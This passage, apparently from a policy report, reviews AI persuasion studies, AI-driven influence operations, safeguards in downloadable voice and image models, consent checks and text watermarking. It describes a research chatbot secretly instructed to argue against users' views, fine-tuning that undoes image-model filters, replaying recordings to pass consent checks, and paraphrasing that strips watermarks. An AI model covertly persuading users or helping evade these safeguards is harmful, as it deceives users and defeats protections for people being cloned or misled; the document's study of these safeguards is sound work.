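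Unlike the other tests, NPR's also checked whether the relevant links on the first page of ordinary search results offered only false information. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than those search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less unchallenged propaganda, even though the chatbot is sometimes wrong.

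### What an open argument can do

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds once it has their attention. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

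| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

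The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

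Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This helps propagandists, who can invent as many claims as they need.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence.

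Most of this persuasion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

The results apply to people who were paid to read and reply. Someone scrolling past a post may give it a few seconds and see one claim. Mass-produced posts may therefore not have a similar effect, though automated accounts might come closer if they could draw strangers into long conversations.

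### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight.

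One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

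The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero.

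Many participants never saw the argument. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% still hadn't encountered the subject by the end. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the approximate effect on those who received it:

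0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Even if everyone had received the argument, the effect would therefore have been about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert passages about basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The timing of the survey accounts for some of the gap. Participants in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterward, but some people had seen the covert argument weeks before they were surveyed. The effect was larger, at 0.099, among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Velez and colleagues didn't survey participants again, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point shift lasted. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests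 that much of it would not have.

A brief mention in an answer about household budgets is closer to a social media post than a 14-minute debate is, so the small effect suggests that a flood of short messages may do little to change minds. Repetition didn't obviously help either. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even the first group averaged fewer than two such conversations, though, so the experiment can't show what hundreds of posts would do.

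Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A chatbot company could lose customers this way, but that risk matters less to a propagandist with disposable accounts.

### Supply, demand and distribution

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), an early statement of the sceptics' case, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that demand and distribution limit how much misinformation people consume more than supply does. If 10,000 people want to read about a conspiracy theory and each has time for five articles a week, they will account for at most 50,000 article views a week, whether propagandists publish a hundred different articles or a hundred thousand. The extra articles mostly take readers from other articles of the same kind.

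Evidence since then largely fits this argument. Several analyses of the 2024 American presidential election concluded that fears of a wave of AI misinformation had been overblown, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Falsehoods still came mostly from crude video edits, memes and altered headlines. The chatbot experiment also showed that an audience can be hard to find, even when participants are paid to hold ten conversations a week. People also rarely ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms.

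Supply could still matter. The 2024 analyses covered weaker models, and demand can be high just after an event such as an attack, when people badly want information that reporters haven't yet published.

Critics reply that AI can also change how widely content spreads. Social media platforms generally show a post to more people when it attracts likes, shares and comments. If AI runs the accounts as well as writing the posts, one operator can also produce that engagement. Many accounts that seem to agree may also make an unusual opinion look common, and they can answer people who object.

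In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook. The service used the model to decide when the accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts, and what they should write. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, by 2026 political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. InternetUA reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns.

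These cases support part of the critics' reply, since the software did work needed to distribute the content. They don't show that the operators reached more people than paid staff could have, or that anyone changed their mind. The number of fake accounts is a poor measure of success because much of their activity can be promoting one another. A better test would count the real people who saw the posts and compare their later opinions with those of similar people who didn't. Most of the data for this test is available only to the platforms.

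The Pravda network tries to get chatbots to repeat its claims, which would let it reach people without needing followers or shares. It would still reach only people who ask a chatbot about those topics.

### Whether personal tailoring helps

A generator can write a different message for every reader, but this is useful only if a message tailored to someone's age, job or opinions persuades them better than a good general argument. The evidence suggests that tailoring usually adds little. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of political microtargeting in existing research as modest. They note an exception in a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, in which only targeted messages clearly moved opinions on a policy related to immigration, although randomly chosen messages moved opinions on basic income about as clearly as targeted ones did.

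The persuasion experiments suggest the same thing, though they didn't test tailoring directly. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI models to provide information, and the number of claims explained most of the models' advantage over people. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

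A long conversation may still tailor content crudely. Someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that matters to them than someone who hears 12, and the model doesn't need to predict which one. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't rule out this explanation for the effect of volume. If it is correct, a propagandist who can hold someone's attention has little need for a personal profile. A profile would matter more in a short advertisement, which has room for only one argument.

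Researchers could isolate the effect of tailoring by having the same model argue for the same position with the same number of claims in every conversation. The model would receive a profile of the person it was talking to in half of the conversations and a stranger's profile in the other half.

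## Do safeguards hold in models that anyone can download?

Safeguards in a downloadable model help only if they still work on other people's computers, where the developer can't watch requests or close accounts. Any protection has to come from how the developer trained the model, which parts it left out, or what users must agree to before they download it.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure a safeguard by how long it would delay someone:

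time to misuse = *t*₁ + *t*₂ · *Q*

Here *t*₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time it takes to make and check one output, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so its developer can concentrate on making *Q* large. With an open-weight model, *t*₁ matters more, and Creţu and colleagues argue that altering the model should take about as much effort as training a new one. Even then, if the first person to alter the model shares the file, *t*₁ for everyone else falls to the time it takes to download it.

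### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a free model that could copy voices from recordings and turn a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Microsoft added a larger version the next day. On 4 September it took down the code and the models, and on 5 September it restored the project's page without the speech code. Microsoft explained in *VibeVoice* (2025), a dated log of the project, that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe the misuse or say how many cases it found.

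Other people already had the files when Microsoft removed the originals. The volunteer project vibevoice-community (2025) made a backup that day and has since added features such as fine-tuning support. Microsoft had little ground to object, because it had published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft's download page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the weights in August 2026. A copy of the company's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, lists only the larger model as disabled.

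On 3 December 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that starts speaking within about a third of a second but offers only preset voices. The first release had already added a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark to its output, so the main new protection was removing the component that converts a recording into a form the model can use. According to the new model's card, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company did this so that people couldn't add voices themselves.

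### Leaving out the encoder

A voice model without its encoder can't clone a new voice in normal use, because the main model doesn't process sound directly. In *Voxtral TTS*, for example, the main model can read a voice only as tokens from the encoder. The public files include a decoder, but it only turns tokens into sound. Someone who has these files and a recording of a neighbour therefore can't turn the recording into tokens for the model. The preset voices work because the developer converted them to tokens in advance.

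*mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists among the limitations an error message that appears whenever a user supplies a reference clip. But outsiders have reported working around this limitation.

In 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its voice model *MegaTTS 3* without the encoder needed to add new voices, citing "security issues." Researchers can instead send in a clip of up to 24 seconds, and if ByteDance finds no safety problem, it adds the converted voice to a shared folder. Other users can then make that voice say anything. This process lets ByteDance check each new voice even though the model runs on other people's computers, but the company doesn't explain what it checks or whether the speaker has to agree.

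Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, at first withheld voice cloning "To prevent abuse" but later changed course. When it published Kyutai TTS in July 2025, it supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead. It wrote on the project page that it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent, and invited volunteers to donate their own.

Six months later Kyutai published Pocket TTS, which can copy a voice from any recording. *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026) reported that five seconds of audio is enough. The model has only 100 million parameters and needs no graphics card. On a MacBook Air it produces speech about six times faster than a person would speak it. Kyutai's documentation, *Pocket TTS*, lists cloning as an ordinary feature and doesn't mention the earlier policy.

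Mistral's motive for leaving out Voxtral's encoder is less clear. The model card, Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, gives no safety reason and directs users who want other voices to the company's own platform. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) reported that developers complained about the missing feature and about the licence, which bars commercial use, unlike the licences of earlier Voxtral models. According to the model card, the licence has this restriction because the preset voices come from datasets that also have it.

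| Model | What the developer kept back | Reason given | How users can add a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 (2025) | Encoder | "Security issues" | Send ByteDance a clip to check |
| Kyutai TTS (July 2025) | Component that converts a voice sample | Preventing abuse and cloning without consent | Donate a voice or suggest a dataset |
| VibeVoice-Realtime (December 2025) | Component that converts a voice sample | Deepfake risk, and a faster start | Ask Microsoft |
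| Voxtral TTS (March 2026) | Encoder | None on the model card | Use Mistral's platform |

Microsoft's reasons come from *VibeVoice* (2025), a copy of its December notice.

A company may withhold its voice encoder for longer if it has a commercial reason to. Mistral sells voice cloning, so it would lose money by giving the encoder away, while Kyutai had no such reason to keep its encoder private. Microsoft also has a cloning product to protect. Its *MAI-Voice-2* describes a hosted model that copies a voice from a clip of 10 to 60 seconds, although the company still withholds its research model VALL-E 2.

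### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to prevent an image model from learning to make harmful pictures. Removing such pictures from the training data isn't enough, because a model can combine things it has seen separately. One trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might produce abusive images without having seen any. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual material, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this advice.

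Creţu and colleagues tested whether this works. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best one found 94% of them, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed no child. If 7% of a two-billion-image dataset showed children, a filter that missed 6% of those pictures would leave

2 billion × 0.07 × 0.06 ≈ 8 million

They then trained image models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They measured how easily each model would make a picture of a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. For ethical and legal reasons, they used glasses instead of trying to produce abusive images. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look.

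The filter made the task only slightly harder. At most 12 prompts were enough to produce, with high probability, a picture of a child wearing glasses, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Less than half an hour of fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The altered model needed about as many prompts as an unfiltered one, and the age difference fell to two years. Fine-tuning also worked when the filter had removed every child from the data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind give "no protection to open-weight models" and limited protection to hosted ones.

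The filter also damaged innocent uses. Filtered models had trouble depicting playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

These models were much smaller than commercial ones and used the design of an early version of Stable Diffusion. Glasses are also an imperfect substitute for sexual content, since they appear in many ordinary photographs. But more images of children would remain after filtering a larger dataset, so Creţu and colleagues expect bigger models to be easier to misuse.

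A developer can instead filter sexual material out of the training data. According to Creţu and colleagues, the second version of Stable Diffusion was trained without the images that a classifier had rated most explicit, but researchers still got sexual pictures from it. An earlier team had more success by removing every image of a person. No prompt they tried then produced a picture of one, but few customers would want an image generator that can't show people.

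Filtering can change what a model is able to depict, but it is also limited when someone wants to copy a particular person, because the user supplies the face or voice. A private individual was probably never in the training data, so removing her would make no difference.

### Suppressing a concept and testing the result

A developer who finds a problem after training can change the weights to suppress it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this concept erasing. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that requests for an unwanted concept produce something else. This is much cheaper than filtering the data again and retraining the model from scratch, and the developer doesn't have to find every picture of the concept in the training data.

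"Erasing" may be too strong a word, since the model can retain a lot of information about the subject. Creţu and colleagues restored a concept that was entirely absent from the training data, so a concept that a developer has only suppressed is unlikely to be harder to restore, though their experiment didn't test this directly.

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the Flux image models, uses both methods. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered pornography and known abuse images from the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then suppressed certain concepts over several rounds of fine-tuning. The company has belonged to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, since March 2025. Membership gives it access to specialised tools for blocking abuse material, according to the charity's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat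 harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

Before each of five releases, the company had an outside firm, Cinder, try to get sexual images of children or of identifiable adults from the model. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts in all. Some were open requests, others were disguised, and some were requests to alter an uploaded photograph. People then classified the images. Cinder also tested unfinished versions, while the company could still change them, and ran the same tests on rival open-weight models.

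The later rounds of fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98%. The finished models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This comparison is useful evidence of marginal risk.

The published results are relative, however, so they don't show how often an attack worked. In a made-up example, if an early version had failed on 40% of prompts, a 77% reduction would leave a failure rate of 9.2% and a 98% reduction would leave 0.8%. Someone who can try hundreds of prompts would probably succeed in either case. Black Forest Labs reports that ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining failures. It supplies filters, and the licences for its most capable models require people to use them. But someone running the model at home can leave the filters out.

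The tests also didn't cover fine-tuning, as the company acknowledges. This is a serious omission because users made more than a thousand adapters depicting real people for the first generation of these models. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to "raise the expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone trying to undo them. They may, but the experiment by Creţu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the barrier is high. The firm that ran the tests could measure the barrier by repeating its 3,800 prompts after an hour, a day and a week of attempts to alter each model.

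### Gated downloads and licence terms

Some developers gate their models, which means people must log in and accept conditions before downloading the files. The European Open Source AI Index lists the largest FLUX.2 model as gated. Kyutai also gates the version of Pocket TTS that can clone voices. Users must share their contact information and agree not to clone anyone's voice without "explicit and lawful consent", according to a copy of the model card, Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*. A second version, which can't clone voices, isn't gated.

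A gate may deter people who don't want to leave a name, and it gives the developer a list of people to contact, but it doesn't check what they do with the model. In April 2026, Kyutai's page on Hugging Face showed 32,600 recent downloads of the gated version and 35,800 of the open one. The gate probably didn't keep most people away from cloning, but the figures leave out anyone who gave up at the gate, and they count downloads rather than people, so they may include repeat downloads by automated software.

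A third party has since republished Kyutai's cloning files without the gate. Kyutai's licence allows anyone to share copies as long as they credit the laboratory. Microsoft had the same problem with VibeVoice. A developer who wants to be able to withdraw a model, or keep it behind a gate, should at least avoid a licence that lets anyone share it.

Stricter licence terms can help against people who have something to lose, but they are unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster who is already breaking the law. A company that builds a product on a model won't want to break the model's licence, and a website may remove a copy if the developer has a legal basis for asking. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to sites and businesses that misuse its models. It published three of the FLUX.2 models under licences that bar commercial use. The two smallest have a permissive licence, but the company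 also found the fewest vulnerabilities in its small models.

Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* for its voice donation project warns donors that Kyutai has limited means of enforcing its terms because the voice collection is open to everyone. The policy advises people not to agree to the public release of their voice if they would object to having it replicated. Kyutai offers to delete a voice on request from the datasets it publishes, but it can't delete copies that others have already made.

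### Rival models without the safeguard

Even a safeguard that nobody can remove does little if people can download a similar model without it. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. The release included everything needed to clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and it came two months before Mistral published Voxtral without its encoder.

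The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on more than five million hours of speech and reports that its voice clones were closer to the original speaker than those from two commercial services, MiniMax and ElevenLabs, in all ten languages tested. Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, tried the model on a recording of his own voice. The larger version was a 4.5-gigabyte download and the smaller one 2.5 gigabytes, and visitors to Hugging Face could use either in a web browser for free. Willison concluded that voice cloning was now available to anyone with a modest graphics card or a browser.

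*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other downloadable voice-cloning systems, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, using recordings of people reading aloud, talking in meetings, expressing emotion and directing air traffic. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system did. Qwen3-TTS produced the clearest words but was weaker on rhythm and intonation, and listeners' rankings of the systems differed from those based on automatic measures. If the systems perform this similarly, someone who can't get one of them loses little by using another.

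The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on how many people switch:

misuse prevented = *N* · (1 − *s*)

Here *N* is the number of people the safeguard stops from misusing this model, and *s* is the share of them who then do the same thing with another tool. If a missing encoder stops 1,000 people and 90% of them switch to Qwen3-TTS, it prevents 100 cases of misuse.

The share of people who switch to another model can differ by language. Kyutai withheld voice cloning from its model in July 2025. In Kyutai's own tests, the model scored 77.1% for likeness to the speaker in English, while CSM, a rival that people could already download, scored 82.5%. In French, Kyutai's model scored 78.7% and the next best, a paid ElevenLabs service, scored 63.8%. Kyutai's decision probably protected French speakers more than English speakers, at least until better French models appeared.

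Substitutes also weaken the case for safeguards in image models. Black Forest Labs presents its rivals' failures as evidence of its own care, and the comparison suggests that its models add less risk. But it also means that someone who wants a sexual image of a colleague can use a rival's model instead. FLUX.2's safeguards would then mainly prevent misuse by people who don't know about the other models or who want the picture quality that only FLUX.2 offers.

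If every developer publishes because a rival already has, capabilities that can be misused gradually spread to more people, as Ovadya and Whittlestone warned. For example, people with a graphics card could already clone voices, but Pocket TTS runs on an ordinary laptop, which makes cloning available to many more.

### Whether delay deters casual misuse

Supporters of imperfect safeguards reply that delay still deters casual users, even when other tools exist. A student who wants to fake a recording of a teacher saying something obscene may lose interest before finding Qwen3-TTS if the first free program they try offers only preset voices.

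Download figures fit this argument but are weak evidence for it. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection page showed 35,100 recent downloads of the older model, which can clone voices, and 649,000 of the real-time model, which can't. Most users seem content with preset voices, though they may have chosen the newer model because it is smaller and faster. It's also impossible to tell from the figures how many people in either group meant to deceive anyone, since even a few hundred fraudsters wouldn't stand out among 35,100 downloads.

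A timed trial would give better evidence. Researchers could recruit beginners, hobbyists and professional engineers, give each a published model with a safeguard, and ask them to make it copy their own voice. The share of each group that succeeded within an hour, a day and a week would show how much *t*₁ varies with skill. If nearly all the beginners gave up but most hobbyists finished in an afternoon, the safeguard would protect people from classmates more than from organised fraud. The researchers should also let some participants use any tool, since a beginner who can't restore a missing encoder may still find a complete model in ten minutes.

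Hosting sites could test gates in a similar way. Hugging Face could show the gate to a random half of the people who try to download a cloning model and count how many in each half finish the download. It would also have to compare later reports of abuse, because a gate could reduce downloads by turning away only honest users who don't want to fill in a form.

To measure actual harm, investigators would need to count misuse across all models before and after a developer adds or removes a safeguard. In a made-up example, a developer withdraws a voice model, and the number of fraudulent recordings traced to it falls from 100 a month to 20, while the number traced to other models rises from 50 to 120. The monthly total falls by only 10, from 150 to 140, even though the count for the withdrawn model falls by 80.

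Such a count requires knowing which model made each recording, and victims and the police rarely do. Because fraud also rises and falls for other reasons, the count would need a comparison group, which could be languages that the withdrawn model reproduces poorly. If fraud with cloned voices fell in English after the withdrawal but stayed the same in those languages, the delay probably deterred some fraudsters.

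## Consent checks, blocked identities and watermarks

Users can remove a safeguard from a downloaded model by deleting its code, but they can't do this with a hosted model. Even on a hosted model, though, a consent check only works if it detects when someone hasn't agreed to be copied, and a watermark only works if it survives whatever people do to the output.

### From a tick-box to a spoken statement

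In the simplest consent check, the user uploads a recording, ticks a box to say that they have the right to clone the voice, and gets the clone. This may make an honest user reconsider, and it gives the company a record to cite in a dispute, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from lying.

A stronger check requires the speaker to record a set sentence of consent. Speech-recognition software confirms the recording contains the right words. A second program reduces the consent recording and the reference clip to numerical voiceprints and compares them. Without this comparison, a man could read the statement in his own voice and upload a recording of his boss. OpenAI requires both recordings for a custom voice to come from the same person.

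In March 2025, researchers tested voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify for Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* by trying to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked for a specific spoken statement, which is hard to fake without a clone from another service.

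That loophole is of limited use to a fraudster, because someone with a clone good enough to pass Descript's check can already deceive people with it and would gain only a better or more convenient copy. The larger problem is that a fraudster whom Descript turns away can go to a service that only asks users to tick a box to confirm consent.

### Hugging Face's consent gate

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a "voice consent gate" that uses a single recording both as proof of consent and as the reference clip. It works in four steps:

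1. A language model writes two new sentences for each session. One gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of vowels and consonants.
2. The speaker reads both sentences aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, not from an uploaded file.
3. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and checks it against the sentences.
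4. If they match, the cloning model uses the recording as its reference clip and can then say whatever the user types.

The service doesn't need to compare voiceprints, because the voice that gives consent is also the voice it clones. Playing an old recording, which worked on Resemble AI, should fail because no old recording contains the new sentences. The wording also protects people from callers who seek a voice sample under a pretext, because anyone reading the sentences aloud would hear themselves agreeing to be cloned.

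Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could produce the sentences with another voice model. Later versions might compare voiceprints or look for evidence that the sound came from a live microphone. In the demonstration, a speaker who agrees once has no control over what the clone says. Anyone who runs the cloning model themselves can also leave out the gate.

### What Speechify was checking in 2026

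Speechify has since added a script for users to read, but law students who tested the service for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) got around it. They found that a user could say anything instead of the script, or skip it by uploading a file, and then tick a box. A user needed only an email address to open an account.

The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the fake message from the New Hampshire primary. Speechify's voices also read a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail. The complaint is addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law. It argues that presenting an ineffective check as a real protection is itself deceptive. The complaint gives only one side, but a regulator could easily repeat the tests.

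Speechify's cheapest plan with voice cloning cost $19 a month. According to the complaint, the company charges for a full year at once, so a fraudster would have to pay about $228. That is small compared with the thousands of dollars a single fake kidnapping can bring in.

According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports in 2025 that it had other safeguards, including customer screening and a voice CAPTCHA, which asks the user to speak. These safeguards hadn't stopped the researchers from cloning their colleague's voice after ticking a box.

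### Blocked lists and customer identification

ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures through a feature called No-Go Voices. A service can build such a list by storing voiceprints of well-known people and refusing any clip that closely matches one. If it refuses clips that are only loosely similar, it will turn away a private person who happens to sound like a senator, but if it requires too close a match, a noisy recording of the senator may get through.

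A list of blocked voices protects politicians better than it protects the people whom fraudsters usually imitate. A company can take a president's voiceprint from public speeches, but it has no voiceprint of a particular finance director or grandchild. Extending the list to everyone would mean giving every cloning company a sample of every person's voice, which would create another privacy risk.

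Identifying customers could help protect private individuals, because the police could trace a clone to whoever made it. In the 2025 test, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address, according to Claburn. Organised criminals could get round stricter identification with stolen documents. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters but it is still worth pressing American companies to do better.

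Video generators have to deal with faces as well as voices. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, people who wanted to appear in videos first recorded themselves, then chose who else could use their likeness, and could withdraw that permission later. The app refused to depict living public figures who hadn't opted in, but it allowed historical ones. In October OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users made disrespectful ones.

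Requiring permission by default protects private people better than a list of blocked identities does, because nobody has to add their names first. The service still has to recognise that a request involves a real person, which is easy when the user uploads a photograph and harder when they describe a neighbour.

### How a text watermark works

If a request gets past these checks, a watermark may still show where the output came from. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposed a scheme for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random. In the simplest version, half the tokens are "green", and the software makes these slightly more likely. The division changes from one token to the next, so the text doesn't keep favouring the same words. Anyone with the key can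 later repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

Suppose a text has 200 words and each word is one token. About 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then

*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance.

Favouring green words changes the model's word probabilities, which can reduce quality. Newer schemes avoid this by keeping each word's overall probability the same and changing only how the software makes the random choice. According to *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), Google uses such a scheme, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. OpenAI has one called textGrain, Meta has released TextSeal, and Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text.

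In the earliest scheme of this type, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

*R*^(1/*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 0.5, and their values of *R* are 0.9 and 0.6, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the model writes "big". The values of *R* will be different after other words, and "large" will be chosen just as often overall. The detector recalculates *R* for each token in a text and checks whether the values are higher than chance would explain.

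With a fixed key, this scheme gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt. Newer versions add fresh randomness, which restores variety but weakens the watermark. 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), a Chinese report, includes a simplified example from the textGrain paper's first author. A model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" might write "warm" 70% of the time with half the possible keys and 30% with the other half, so the average over all keys is still 50%.

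The watermark can only be placed where the model could reasonably have chosen a different word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia", so there is nowhere to put a mark. Code and mathematics carry less of a watermark for the same reason. Anthropic found no effect on Claude's writing in internal tests, and Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked some of Gemini's answers.

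### Detection before and after editing

Sander and colleagues at Meta compared several watermarking schemes on 200-token answers from a small open-weight model, with the detectors set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand. The detectors found 89% of the marked answers for both SynthID-Text and textGrain, and 91% for TextSeal2, Meta's newest scheme.

The gap was much wider when the researchers used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A smaller model drafts several tokens, and the main model keeps the acceptable ones and replaces the first one it rejects. About a third of the text in these tests came from such replacements, where older schemes lose some of their signal. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, but only to 89% for TextSeal2. OpenAI's method for speculative decoding raised textGrain's result to 84%, but produced 5% fewer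 tokens per round. Meta was testing its own scheme against its rivals', but the results show that a method of speeding up a model can affect its watermark more than the choice of scheme does.

Editing does more damage. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives OpenAI's results for textGrain, with a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts. The detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400. In another test on 400-token texts, replacing words with synonyms reduced detection as follows:

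| Share of words replaced | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

A small edit can do this much damage because the detector uses the preceding tokens to check each one. Changing a word therefore spoils the check on that word and on those just after it. If someone changes a share *e* of the words at random, and each check uses *k* preceding words, the share of checks that remain intact is

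(1 − *e*)^(*k* + 1)

The 200-word text in the earlier example had 30 more green words than expected. If each check uses one preceding word, changing a quarter of the text reduces the excess to about 17 and *z* to 2.4. With three preceding words, the excess falls to about 9.5 and *z* to 1.3, well below the 2.3 needed to keep false alarms to 1%. Using fewer preceding words helps the watermark survive editing, but the pattern repeats more often and is easier for outsiders to work out.

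Translation and paraphrasing also weaken the watermark, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes it. A propagandist who already uses a language model to produce a thousand versions of a claim could have a model that doesn't watermark its output do the rewriting.

### False alarms and missing marks

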